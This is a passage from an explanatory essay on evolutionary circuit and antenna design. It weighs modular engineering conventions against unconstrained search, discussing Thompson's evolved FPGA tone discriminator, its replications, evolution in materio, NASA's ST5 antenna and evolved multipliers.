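Engineers often don't know where the weak interactions are. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) describes Intel's work on its Itanium processor, which involved up to 500 people. Separate groups designed the modules without knowing exactly how they would fit together. When the team first put the modules together on a plan in 1996, the chip was too big to manufacture economically. Intel solved this by moving to a new manufacturing process that shrank every wire and transistor. When the engineers then tried to speed up the slowest signals, changes to one module disrupted the timing in others,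 which could affect the work of several hundred people.

To study such mistakes, Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated designs made up of yes-or-no decisions that interacted in a known pattern. The simulated designers divided the decisions into modules that could be finer or coarser than the true pattern, then tried to improve the designs by making small changes and recombining modules. Modules that were too coarse slowed improvement and could lead designers to settle too early on an inferior design, while modules that were too fine could leave them cycling through designs without improving at all. Having too many modules did more harm than having too few.

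Two teams that each control one switch can end up going in circles. Suppose the first team's module works best when the switches match, and the second team's works best when they differ. Starting from 00, the second team changes its switch to get 01. The first team responds with 11, the second with 10, and the first with 00. Each change improves the module of the team that makes it, but the product ends up where it began. A single team in charge of both switches would have seen that the modules' combined performance never changed.

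Ethiraj and Levinthal's results complicate the case for modules. They found that a moderate amount of disturbance between modules was useful because it kept the simulated designers from ending their search too soon. They also cite work suggesting that a company is unlikely ever to find the best way to divide a complex product into modules. But their model doesn't justify abandoning modules, because modularity helped the designers a great deal when they knew the true pattern of interactions.

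### What clocks and linear ranges provide

*Concurrent computing machines and physical space-time*, by Matherat and Jaekel, explains why chip designers restrict timing as well as structure. A latch is a memory circuit that copies its input while a control signal is on and holds the last value when the signal goes off. If the input changes just as the signal is going off, the latch can stay at an intermediate voltage for an unlimited time and then settle on either value. Designers prevent this by making the clock slow enough for the inputs to settle first. The clock also lets engineers check a circuit's logic without knowing the exact speed of its gates, which then affects only how fast the clock can run.

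Matherat and Jaekel observe that distributing a chip's clock signal takes up more and more resources, and they consider clockless circuits a possible next step. But they regard modularity as necessary with or without a clock, because nobody can test a large circuit in all its states. A memory of 100 bits has about 1.3 × 10^30 states, and testing them at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. If the memory is split into ten independent blocks of ten bits, each block has 1,024 states, which makes only 10,240 to test. Engineers can test the simple parts and then prove that the combination works, as long as the parts interact only in the ways the proof assumes.

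Keeping a circuit in its linear range offers a similar advantage. For a small change h around an operating point x, a smooth function is nearly a straight line:

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)h

The straight line's error shrinks roughly with the square of the signal h, so halving h cuts the error to about a quarter. In a bipolar transistor, the current grows about 2.72 times for every 25 millivolts added to the control voltage. Adding one millivolt raises the current by 4.08 per cent, close to the 4 per cent the straight line predicts. Adding 25 millivolts raises it by 172 per cent, far more than the predicted 100. An amplifier designer can therefore rely on the straight line if the signal stays within a millivolt or so.

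Linearity also lets engineers predict more from fewer tests. If effects add up, an engineer who has tested each change alone can predict the effect of any combination. Any ordinary signal is a sum of sine waves, and a linear circuit's response to that sum is the sum of its responses to each wave. Engineers who have measured the circuit's response to each frequency can therefore predict its response to signals they never tried.

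Engineers often sacrifice performance to get this predictability. Suppose an amplifier multiplies its input by 10,000, and a feedback connection subtracts 1 per cent of the output from the input. The overall gain is then

10,000 / (1 + 10,000 × 0.01) = 99.0

If ageing halves the amplifier's own gain to 5,000, the overall gain falls only to 98.0. The designer has given up 99 per cent of the available gain so that a large change in the components barely affects the circuit. The evolved oscillator in the previous section had no such tolerance for changes in its gates.

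Feedback can make an amplifier oscillate, but engineers can use linear theory to predict when this will happen. If a signal going round the feedback loop passes through three identical stages, there is one frequency at which each stage delays a sine wave by a sixth of a cycle and halves its size. Together the stages delay it by half a cycle, so what should have been subtracted is now added, and they reduce it to an eighth. The circuit will start to oscillate when the gain round the loop reaches 8. A designer who keeps the gain at 4 has a stability margin of two, because the gain could double before the circuit became unstable. The amplifier above has a loop gain of 100, so it could not use three identical stages. The usual solution is to make one stage much slower than the others.

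The margin applies only while signals stay near the operating point, because a large enough signal can destabilize a circuit that is stable according to linear theory. An engineer could also measure the margin on an evolved amplifier that happened to operate in a linear range, so it isn't exclusive to human designs. A circuit whose gates swing constantly between their extremes has no single operating point, so the engineer would need a harder method to find out how close it is to failure.

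### The no-free-lunch theorems

Wolpert and Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They concern a finite set of designs and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function f that gives every design a score. A search algorithm a tests m different designs, choosing each one in light of the scores so far, and ends up with a list of scores d. The main theorem states that for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any m and any list d,

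Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where each sum runs over every possible function f. In words, if all possible problems count equally, every algorithm has the same chance of producing any given list of scores. It follows that no algorithm finds better designs than another on average, and none does better than testing designs at random.

If three designs, A, B and C, can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible problems. An algorithm that always tests A and B will find a 1 in six of them. An algorithm that tests A first, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0, looks cleverer but also finds a 1 in six.

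The theorem counts only tests of new designs, so an algorithm that keeps retesting old ones can do worse. It also leaves out the computing time spent choosing what to test. Its most important limit is that it gives equal weight to every possible problem, and in nearly all of them the scores are random. In the average problem, knowing that 101110 scores 11 doesn't help predict the score of 101111. Physical circuits are different because a small change often has a small effect.

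Schumacher, Vose and Whitley (2001) later made this limit precise in *The No Free Lunch and Problem Description Length*. They proved that algorithms perform equally over a set of problems exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any problem's scores among the designs gives a problem that is also in the set. A set containing only problems where similar designs have similar scores usually fails this condition, because shuffling the scores destroys the similarity.

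The theorems imply that an algorithm can beat random testing only if its assumptions fit the problem. They therefore don't show that evolution is a poor method for designing circuits. They also don't show that using modules is a good one, because a search restricted to modular designs gets no advantage when all problems count equally.

The encodings used in evolutionary algorithms contain human design assumptions. Suppose four bits set a component's value, and the best value is 8. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so an algorithm at 7 has to flip all four bits at once to reach 8. In Gray code, another way of writing numbers in bits, 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100, so one flip is enough. The components and scores are the same in both cases, but the engineer's choice of code determines which designs are one bit flip apart. Crossover adds the assumption that pieces of one successful design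 will often work inside another.

So evolution still relies on assumptions, but they are about which designs are similar rather than how parts should interact. These are usually less restrictive. A rule against unclocked feedback excludes every circuit that uses it, whereas an awkward encoding usually leaves those circuits in the design space but makes them harder to reach.

### Modules that evolve by themselves

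If modules help blind search as well as human designers, they should sometimes evolve without anyone requiring them. Kashtan and Alon tested this in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). They evolved simulated circuits of simple logic gates with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W. One goal was to calculate

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. The other goal had OR in place of AND. The two goals require different answers for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, but they share the same two XOR calculations.

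Evolution produced working circuits with tangled wiring when the goal stayed the same. When the researchers switched between the two goals every 20 generations, it produced modular circuits, with a separate section for each XOR and another to combine the results. After a switch, the population could adapt within a few generations by rewiring the combining section. Switching between goals that had no parts in common didn't produce modules, and modular circuits lost their modules when the goal stopped changing.

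This agrees with Parnas, who told programmers to put boundaries around whatever was likely to change. It also limits Simon's argument, because the circuits with a fixed goal worked even though they had no modules imposed on them and didn't develop any. In a small product that will never change, modules may mainly benefit the people who have to understand it.

Modularity has causes other than changing goals. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small neural networks to detect whether there was an object on both sides of an eight-pixel input, with four pixels on the left and four on the right. In 50 runs, selection rewarded only correct answers. In another 50, it also favoured networks with fewer connections. Longer wiring has a similar drawback in animals, where it uses more energy, and in chips, where it costs the maker more money.

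The researchers measured modularity as the share of connections that fall inside modules, minus the share expected by chance. After 25,000 generations, modularity was 0.42 in the networks with a connection cost and 0.18 in those without one. The goal stayed the same during these runs, so a connection cost was enough to produce modules. The networks with the cost also adapted faster to new tasks.

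Something similar can happen in the genotype. Stern describes work by Peter Angeline on genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by swapping sections between them, a process called crossover. The evolved programs contained long stretches of code that did nothing when run, but could improve the expected scores of a program's descendants by making crossover less likely to break up a useful block. A block of ten instructions has nine places where a cut would split it. In a program of 20 instructions, a random cut has a 47 per cent chance of hitting one of them. In a program of 200, most of it inert, the chance is under 5 per cent.

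Supporters of unconstrained evolution can accept all these results and still object to human conventions. They can argue that if modules are useful, the search will find them under suitable conditions, perhaps with better boundaries than an engineer would choose. Critics can answer that somebody has to provide those conditions. Kashtan and Alon chose goals that shared parts, and Clune and colleagues chose to penalize connections. But an engineer can penalize connections without knowing where the modules should be, so this constrains the design much less than drawing the boundaries in advance.

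Evolved modules needn't be the ones a person would choose. The eight-pixel task has an obvious division into left and right, but none of the networks selected only for correct answers had modules that separated the two sides. With a connection cost, 56 per cent did. In the other 44 per cent, the best division the researchers' program could find still put some left and right inputs in the same module.

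Even a clear boundary in the wiring may not correspond to a division of labour. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) trained small artificial networks built from separate modules and found that this structure didn't in general make each module specialise in its own part of the task. Specialisation appeared only when the task had separable parts, and it was more likely when resources were tight. These networks learned by training instead of evolution, but the result is a reason not to infer functions from a wiring diagram alone.

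Calcott identifies another difference between evolved and engineered modules. A software module has an interface, a fixed description of what it accepts and returns, so a programmer can rewrite its contents and it will still work with the rest of the system. Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg's influential biological definition requires only that separate sets of genes affect separate traits. A module can meet that definition without a stable interface. An engineer who wanted to replace such a module would first have to work out what the rest of the system needed from it.

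## A circuit evolved without design rules

The arguments on both sides so far rely heavily on models, simulations and examples worked out on paper. Thompson's tone circuit was a physical device, and it is still the standard evidence that a search can find working designs outside human design conventions. According to Thompson, it was also the first circuit evolved directly on an FPGA.

### The task and the chip

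The circuit received a square wave, a signal that alternates abruptly between two voltages, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. It had to hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Thompson saw this as a first step towards pattern recognition and signal processing, though he could also imagine such a circuit decoding data sent over a telephone line.

Telling a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone is easy with a clock. An engineer could use a four-bit counter to count the ticks of a 100 kHz clock while the input is high. In each cycle, the input stays high for 50 ticks at 1 kHz and 5 ticks at 10 kHz, so only the slower tone reaches 16, where the counter overflows. But Thompson provided no clock, and no outside resistors or capacitors from which to make a timer or filter. The circuit had only 100 logic cells, each of which passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds. A signal that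 went through all 100 in a row would come out within half a microsecond, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100 microseconds. Thompson writes that many people thought the task would be impossible.

Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, a chip with 4,096 cells in a 64 by 64 grid. Each cell could apply a logic function to signals from its four neighbours and send the result to any of them. It could also pass a neighbour's signal straight across while computing something else. The genotype was the raw configuration data, 18 bits per cell and 1,800 in all. Every internal connection runs in one direction only, so no configuration could join two outputs and damage the chip. He could therefore load random strings without checking them first.

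His choices still constrained the search. He fixed the positions of the input and output in advance. His encoding also left out the chip's longer wires, which spanned 4, 16 or 64 cells, and the storage element in every cell.

### The score

Thompson started with 50 random bit strings. In each generation, the algorithm copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. The probability of crossover was 0.7, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

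To test a candidate, the equipment reset the chip, loaded the configuration and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order. An integrator, a circuit that adds up a voltage over time, gave one reading for each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the score was

|k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|

A candidate did well if its average output voltage differed greatly between the tones. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so either tone could produce the higher voltage. Thompson allowed both because a search is more likely to succeed when there are more solutions to find.

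The constants k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973 correct a small bias in the measurements. A circuit that connects its input directly to its output is high half the time at either frequency, so it should score zero. But the constants imply that the integrator read about 0.7 per cent higher for such a circuit at 1 kHz than at 10 kHz. Without the correction, these circuits received a small positive score and became a local optimum that the population couldn't escape.

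The threshold score from Thompson's failed early attempts had the opposite fault of missing real progress. If a circuit gives 5 volts for both tones and a mutation lowers its output to 4 volts for one of them, the threshold score stays the same, because 4 volts still counts as a 1. The average-voltage score rises from zero to a fifth of its maximum, so selection can favour the mutation.

Testing 50 candidates for 5 seconds each over 5,000 generations takes 1,250,000 seconds, or about 14.5 days. This fits Thompson's figure of two to three weeks for the whole experiment, including some time for calculating and saving data. He worked on another project while it ran.

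There are 2^1,800 possible genotypes, or about 10^542, so those 250,000 tests covered roughly one in every 3 × 10^536. That ratio exaggerates the difficulty, because many genotypes describe circuits that behave identically. If only 600 of the bits mattered, for example, about 10^361 genotypes would give the same working circuit, but random testing would still need more than 10^180 attempts on average to find one. The search could succeed only because the score rewarded partial progress.

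### From random strings to a working circuit

Thompson kept an oscilloscope connected to the output throughout the run and photographed the behaviour of the best circuit.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| First | Steady 5 volts | Steady 5 volts |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Roughly a copy of the input |
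| 1,100 | Almost steady 5 volts | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with irregular waveforms | Mostly low, with irregular waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 4,100 | Steady 0 volts | Steady 5 volts |

The best circuit in the first generation produced an output unrelated to its input and scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was copying the input but adding a fast ripple to the high parts of the wave. The ripple was too fast for the chip's gates to switch fully between 0 and 1, so the voltage wavered slightly below its normal high level. This was an early sign that the circuit wasn't working as a digital one.

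Between generations 1,100 and 1,400, the leading circuit lost its tidy response to the 1 kHz tone. Selection could favour this because the score depended on the difference between the average outputs for the two tones. At generation 1,100, those averages were about 5 volts and 2.5 volts, a difference of 2.5. A circuit that averaged 4 volts and 1 volt would look worse on the oscilloscope but have a difference of 3. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". At some point before generation 2,800, the leading circuit also switched which tone gave the high output, which the scoring permitted.

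The output looked perfect in the photograph from generation 3,500, although rare spikes remained until about generation 4,100. Another thousand generations made no visible difference. When the tone changed, the finished circuit switched between 0 and 5 volts with no perceptible delay.

The members of the population had become genetically similar before the scores began to rise. Thompson notes that this contradicts the usual view that genetic algorithms explore through a varied population. Mutation therefore probably contributed more than crossover in this run.

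### Which cells mattered

The finished circuit contained many feedback paths and no obvious modules. To find out which parts were necessary, Thompson first traced every route by which a signal could reach the output. About half the cells and wires had no such route, and he removed them from the diagram.

He then used a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its function's output to a constant 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If performance dropped, the program released the cell. If not, it left the clamp in place and tried another cell.

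This method was unreliable in the top left corner of the circuit, where each cell had a tiny effect. If a test can't detect losses smaller than 0.5 per cent, for instance, ten clamps that each reduce performance by 0.1 per cent will all pass, and together they will make the circuit 1 per cent worse. For these cells, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to look for occasional spikes. He was left with 32 cells that he couldn't clamp without harming the circuit. The program clamped cells one by one in random order, so 32 may not be the minimum.

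Thompson had already removed some of the 32 cells from the diagram because no connected path led from them to the output. Holding the output of most of these cells constant had a small effect, such as stray pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed. But doing the same to one cell near the bottom right severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though none of its neighbours used its function's output. Two active connections also passed through this cell. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

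### The rules it breaks

The circuit breaks most of the conventions of digital design. It has no clock and no signals to indicate when data is ready. Its feedback loops run freely, and nobody divided it into modules. Its timing depends entirely on the physical behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature, so it worked perfectly only over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved.

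Digital designers also assume that cells affect each other only through their connections, but the cells with no path to the output still affected it. The evidence that the circuit used voltages between 0 and 1 is less direct. Its output was cleanly digital by the end, but Thompson inferred from the strange waveforms midway through the run that the inside was probably still analogue.

Thompson's result is good evidence that an evolutionary search can find a working circuit that the usual rules exclude. It is weaker evidence that the rules exclude a better circuit, because he also withheld the clock that a conventional solution would use. He thought it "reasonable to claim" that a human designer would need significantly more silicon, but added that such claims are always open to attack from "genius designers". He had no human design to compare it with. An engineer given the 100 kHz clock from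 outside the circuit would need only a four-bit counter and a little extra logic, which might well fit in fewer than 32 cells.

Popular accounts often drop these qualifications. A Hacker News comment by rkagerer describes the result as "a mere 37 logic gates" and more compact than anything a human engineer would ever produce. The paper reports 32 cells, and a cell can do more than a two-input gate. The comment also presents electromagnetic effects between unconnected cells as fact, but Thompson offered them only as a possible explanation.

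The algorithm used the same scoring formula throughout, and the first winner was ahead because of noise. *Creatures from primordial silicone*, a repost of an early magazine article, wrongly says that the algorithm first looked for signs that a circuit's output was not completely random. In his paper, Thompson asks whether the circuit would work less well on another chip of the same type, but he tests only a move to another part of the same chip. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* reports his question as a prediction that the circuit would very likely work less well.

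### The loss and return of an open chip

Other researchers evolved circuits that ignored the digital rules in the 1990s. In *Evolution in Materio*, Harding, Miller and Rietman describe an oscillator that Huelsbergen and colleagues evolved on an FPGA, using a genotype of about 10,000 bits. A digital oscillator should produce a square wave, but this one produced a sawtooth that moved between about 1.5 and 3.8 volts, with random spikes above 5. The chip would read voltages at or below the lower figure as a 0 and voltages at or above the upper figure as a 1. The signal therefore spent nearly all its time between the two, in the range that digital circuits are designed to cross as quickly as possible.

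Commercial FPGAs were awkward for this research even when suitable ones were available. Layzell complained in 1998 that researchers could not control a chip's architecture or basic elements, and could reach only a small region of it with test equipment. He built his own test board instead.

Xilinx then discontinued the whole XC6200 series. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, explain that this was a major setback because Xilinx had published the format of the XC6200's configuration data, so researchers knew what each bit did. (This is Derek Whitley of Indiana University, not the Whitley who wrote the genetic algorithm tutorial.) Manufacturers stopped documenting the format and began to encrypt it, for reasons of cost and security. The paper attributes the halt in research like Thompson's to this change, but acknowledges that the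 literature gives other reasons, such as slow tests and the difficulty of scaling up.

Project IceStorm made the format of another chip family public in 2015, when it released its first results from reverse-engineering Lattice's cheap iCE40 FPGAs. Whitley and colleagues used one of these chips six years later, which suggests that lack of access wasn't the only obstacle. They evolved a 6-by-16 grid of 96 blocks, each with 864 configuration bits, so an unrestricted genotype would have been 82,944 bits long. To shorten it, they let each block receive signals from at most two of its eight neighbours and perform one logic function. Their circuits had no clock.

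The first task was to make the output voltage vary as much as possible. The score was the average change between consecutive voltages across 500 samples. A population of 50 improved considerably in 100 generations, with long periods of slow progress between sudden jumps. Whitley and colleagues attribute the jumps to groups of blocks that developed while disconnected from the output, until a single mutation connected them. Some circuit encodings allow similar neutral changes in unused nodes.

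The second task, adapted from one of Thompson's experiments, was to produce a pulse every millisecond. The score was

1 / |f − n|

where f is the target number of pulses in one second and n is the number counted. Missing by 100 pulses scores 0.01, missing by four scores 0.25, and missing by one scores 1. The best circuit reached the maximum after about 75 generations. But its output sat at a high voltage with dips at irregular intervals, and the equipment counted a pulse each time the voltage recovered. When the researchers measured the circuit repeatedly, the count missed the target by as much as 100. A circuit that unsteady will sometimes hit the target by chance, so the maximum score says more about one good second than about a stable oscillator. The result does show that the method works on a modern chip, though the circuit also depended on the individual chip and its temperature.

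Whitley and colleagues were still working on the tone discriminator when they published. The documentation for *BitstreamEvolution*, the team's open-source software, lists scores for pulse counts and voltage variation but none for telling tones apart. The following year, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported a replication of Thompson's experiment that successfully evolved a tone discriminator on an iCE40 chip. The replication makes it unlikely that Thompson's success depended on a peculiarity of the XC6216.

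The same paper reports more than 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches. Uploading a design took Whitley and colleagues about 3.5 seconds, so 250,000 uploads would have taken ten days. A 130-fold increase in speed would reduce that to under two hours. In *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs*, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) removed redundant data from the configuration files, which they estimate saves more than 11 hours in an experiment of that size. Neither improvement shortens the time needed to test each circuit on the tones.

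### Faster tasks on unclocked chips

Tasks with faster signals allow much shorter tests. In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024), Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues used an FPGA with lookup tables that a program can rewrite in less than a microsecond. A lookup table lists a cell's output for every combination of its inputs. The researchers connected the cells at random, with feedback and no clock, then kept the wiring fixed and evolved the tables.

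The researchers evolved a network of 100 cells to recognise handwritten digits from images reduced to 32 bits. Their population of 100 networks ran for 10,000 generations, which required a million tests of 2,000 images each. At 0.32 microseconds per image, the chip needed about 11 minutes for these tests, but transferring and processing the results extended the run to several hours.

Before evolution, the best network got about 31 per cent of the digits right, and only with the help of a conventional classifier trained to interpret its outputs. After evolution, it got almost 60 per cent right, and the classifier made little difference. The researchers estimated that a conventional neural network could reach about 87 per cent on the same reduced images. A few trials with 500 cells reached 70 per cent or more, so network size may account for part of the gap. The researchers hadn't yet compared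 the size and power consumption of their circuits with those of conventional hardware.

Two other tasks depended more directly on timing. In one, a network of 24 cells received a number from 0 to 15 and had to make its output fluctuate faster for larger numbers. The correlation between the number and the rate reached 0.98. In the other, a network of 100 cells had to repeat a stream of bits with a delay of three bits, and it evolved to do this perfectly in under 250 generations. With no conventional memory, it had to hold the earlier bits in the delays and capacitance of the hardware. Both results support Thompson's view that clocked design leaves useful physical behaviour unused. However, the delay in the memory task was only about half a microsecond, far shorter than the periods his circuit had to distinguish.

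### Evolution in other materials

Harding and colleagues infer from Thompson's work that if a search can exploit the physics of silicon without a model of it, it might also work in materials that nobody knows how to design with. They call this approach "evolution in materio".

Julian Miller, one of the paper's three authors, had suggested using liquid crystal, the material in flat displays. Its molecules can flow like a liquid but tend to point in the same direction. Harding and colleagues took the glass sandwich out of an ordinary display and connected it to a board with 64 contacts. The genotype determined which contacts received the input signal, which one was connected to the output, and which received one of five constant voltages. The search also set those voltages, between −10 and +10 volts. The population had 40 members, each run lasted up to 100 generations, and each generation took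 about a minute.

The task resembled Thompson's, with tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. The output had to stay below 0.1 volts for the lower tone and above 0.1 volts for the higher one, and the score was the percentage of samples on the correct side. This score used a threshold, like the method that had failed for Thompson, but a circuit could earn partial credit for the samples it got right.

Some runs failed. In a successful one, the output was unstable but on the correct side most of the time for both tones. When the researchers reloaded a successful configuration, it no longer worked, but the behaviour returned after two or three more generations of evolution. They couldn't tell whether the liquid crystal or some other part of the equipment caused the instability.

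The researchers assumed that the display was acting as a network of resistors and capacitors, and acknowledged that they had not yet proved the liquid crystal was responsible for the result. Engineers can make a basic filter for tones this far apart from one resistor and one capacitor, so the device had no practical advantage. It is interesting because the search produced it without any method for designing circuits in liquid crystal.

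A similar search, run in simulation, produced a working logic gate that used thermal noise, which designers normally try to suppress. Harding and colleagues describe this work by Thompson and Christoph Wasshuber on single-electron transistors, which people expected to operate at absolute zero. Thompson and Wasshuber simulated the transistors at 0.34 degrees above absolute zero, where random thermal motion disturbs them significantly.

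By 2015, researchers at the University of Twente had evolved a physical network of nanoparticles into reconfigurable logic gates. The title of their paper, cited in the University of Twente's *Darwin on a Chip*, describes the network as "designless". R&D World's *Darwin on a Chip* (2015) reported that the circuits were comparable in size to conventional ones.

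## Whether searched hardware beats expert hardware

Thompson had no human-designed tone discriminator to compare with his evolved one. Other researchers have compared searched hardware with expert hardware, and several have reported large wins for the searched designs. The significance of those wins depends on what the searched designs were compared with and who measured the results.

### What a fair comparison needs

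The baseline for searched hardware should be the best expert design for the job, because a textbook circuit is easier to beat. Both designs should also meet the same specification. If one amplifier is 20 per cent efficient over a 60 GHz band and another is 30 per cent efficient over a 20 GHz band, which is better depends on how wide a band the radio needs.

The two sides also need similar budgets, counting engineers' time, computing time and the number of prototypes. Somebody has to build and measure both designs, since a search can win in simulation by exploiting an error in the simulator.

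Even when a search beats an expert in a fair comparison, the expert's design conventions may not be the reason. A program that tries a million versions of a conventional layout may beat an engineer who tried twenty. To find out how a convention affects performance, researchers have to run the same search with and without it, as Thompson and colleagues did with the robot's clock. To show that evolution in particular produced the advantage, they would also have to try another kind of search on the same problem.

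### The ST5 antenna

NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) on 22 March 2006, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*. Each satellite needed antennas that could receive at about 7.2 GHz and transmit at about 8.5 GHz. The specification in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) required the antenna to weigh less than 165 grams and fit within about 15 centimetres in height and diameter. It also required the signal at every angle from 40 to 80 degrees from the antenna's axis to be at least as strong as that from an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions.

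The specification also limited how much of the signal could bounce back from the antenna instead of going out. Engineers measure this with the standing wave ratio s, the highest voltage along the feed line divided by the lowest. The share of the power that is reflected is

((s − 1) / (s + 1))²

The limits were 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving, which allow reflections of about 0.8 and 4 per cent.

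New Mexico State University's Physical Science Laboratory had the contract for the antennas and used conventional methods to design one with four wires wound in a helix. Lohn's team worked separately, using two evolutionary algorithms. In one, the genotype was a small program of drawing commands, such as "turn 30 degrees" and "add a wire one centimetre long", and the commands could branch. In the other, the genotype was a list of coordinates for the bends in an unbranched wire.

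The team chose part of the antenna's structure themselves. Each algorithm designed a single arm, and the software made the antenna from four copies, each turned 90 degrees from the last. The algorithms scored every candidate in simulation. To allow for imprecise manufacturing, the branching version tested each design several times with small random changes to its joint angles and wire thicknesses, and kept only the worst score.

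Lohn and colleagues built the best antenna from each algorithm and published measurements of the branched one. In the test chamber it had the required gain, but its standing wave ratio was slightly above the limits. They blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would comply once the mismatch was corrected. They still described it as "100% compliant", which the measurements did not quite support.

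The evolved antenna took an estimated three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. It needed no matching network or phasing circuit, but it was slightly difficult to make without automated wire-forming machines.

The two antennas were designed for different targets, however. Mission managers had issued an additional "desired" pattern with much more gain near the horizon, about 2.5 times the ideal antenna's at 90 degrees. The contractor designed the helix for this pattern, and the managers were willing to accept it even though it didn't strictly meet the original requirement. The evolutionary team aimed only at the original requirement, and each antenna did well on the target it was designed for.

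NASA then changed the requirements during flight-qualification testing. According to SpaceNews, the first design had taken about 10 hours of computing, and the team produced a new one in less than a month. This is good evidence that evolutionary design can adapt quickly to new requirements, because the engineers had to change little besides the score.

*Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hornby, Globus and colleagues, 2006) reports a later, fairer comparison. Each satellite carried two antennas, one on the top and one on the bottom, so different pairs were tested on a model of the spacecraft. Two professionally designed helices reached 38 per cent efficiency, a helix with an evolved antenna reached 80 per cent, and two evolved antennas reached 93 per cent. The measured difference is large, but some of it may be because the helix was designed for a different target.

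*Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) is a journal account published five years after the launch. The ST5 antenna remains one of the strongest cases for evolution itself, since the algorithm determined the shape of the antenna's arm. But Lohn's team deliberately didn't compare their algorithms with any other search method, so another one might have done as well.

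### Evolved and approximate digital circuits

Digital circuits allow a cleaner comparison because anyone can count the gates. To multiply two 2-bit numbers, a₁a₀ and b₁b₀, the textbook circuit first uses four AND gates to form the products a₀b₀, a₁b₀, a₀b₁ and a₁b₁. The first of these is the lowest bit of the answer. Two half adders, standard modules that each contain an XOR gate and an AND gate, supply the other three bits:

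second bit = a₁b₀ XOR a₀b₁

carry = a₁b₀ AND a₀b₁

third bit = a₁b₁ XOR carry

fourth bit = a₁b₁ AND carry

That makes eight gates, but the last one is unnecessary. The carry is 1 only when all four input bits are 1, and a₁b₁ is then also 1, so the fourth output bit always equals the carry. Julian Miller and his colleagues evolved multipliers of this size with seven gates.

This is a small but exact example of how modular design can waste a gate. A half adder has to work for any pair of inputs, but the inputs to the second one here are related, and an engineer who treats it as a sealed unit won't notice. But an ordinary logic-optimisation program can also find the spare gate, so a search that beats the textbook circuit has not necessarily improved on good engineering practice.

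The saving also appears in larger circuits. The textbook 4-bit multiplier has 64 two-input gates. In *Towards the Automatic Design of More Efficient Digital Circuits*, Vassilev, Job and Miller (2000) reduced this to 57, a saving of 11 per cent, by starting from the conventional circuit and using neutral mutations to move the search towards smaller ones. However, a circuit with fewer gates isn't necessarily faster and doesn't necessarily use less power.

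Checking correctness is the main obstacle to evolving larger circuits. A 4-bit multiplier has 256 possible input combinations, but a circuit with 40 inputs has about a trillion. *Formal Verification of Candidate Solutions for Post-Synthesis Evolutionary Optimization in Evolvable Hardware* (Vasicek and Sekanina, 2011) describes a way to avoid testing them all. The method starts from a working circuit and uses a program that can prove whether a mutated version always gives the same answers. The evolved circuits had 37.8 per cent fewer gates on average than those from SIS, a conventional design program.

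SIS dates from the early 1990s, so it was already an old baseline, and the evolutionary search used far more computing time. The comparison shows that SIS left many unnecessary gates, but an engineer choosing a method would want to know how evolution compares with the best current program given the same computing time.

The same researchers have also evolved approximate circuits, which are allowed to make some mistakes in return for being smaller or using less power. This can be a good trade in image processing, where nobody will notice a slightly wrong pixel. It also makes unfair comparisons easy. Kulkarni, Gupta and Ercegovac designed a 2-bit multiplier by hand that gives the right answer for 15 of the 16 possible inputs but says that 3 × 3 is 7. It needs only five gates:

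lowest bit = a₀b₀

second bit = a₁b₀ OR a₀b₁

third bit = a₁b₁

An evolved approximate circuit with six gates would beat the exact seven-gate one but lose to this human design if it made the same number of mistakes. The fair baseline is therefore another approximate circuit with the same error. *Evolutionary Approach to Approximate Digital Circuits Design* (Vasicek and Sekanina, 2015) used a method suited to this comparison. It fixed the amount of hardware and evolved the circuit with the smallest error. The paper reported multipliers and median filters that compared very well with other available versions.

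Researchers usually judge these circuits by calculation, without building them. Skipping the physical test is less of a problem than it would be for an antenna, because standard gates are designed to behave as their digital description predicts. The search can rearrange the gates freely, but it relies on this human convention for its calculated results to be trustworthy.

### Machine-designed radio chips

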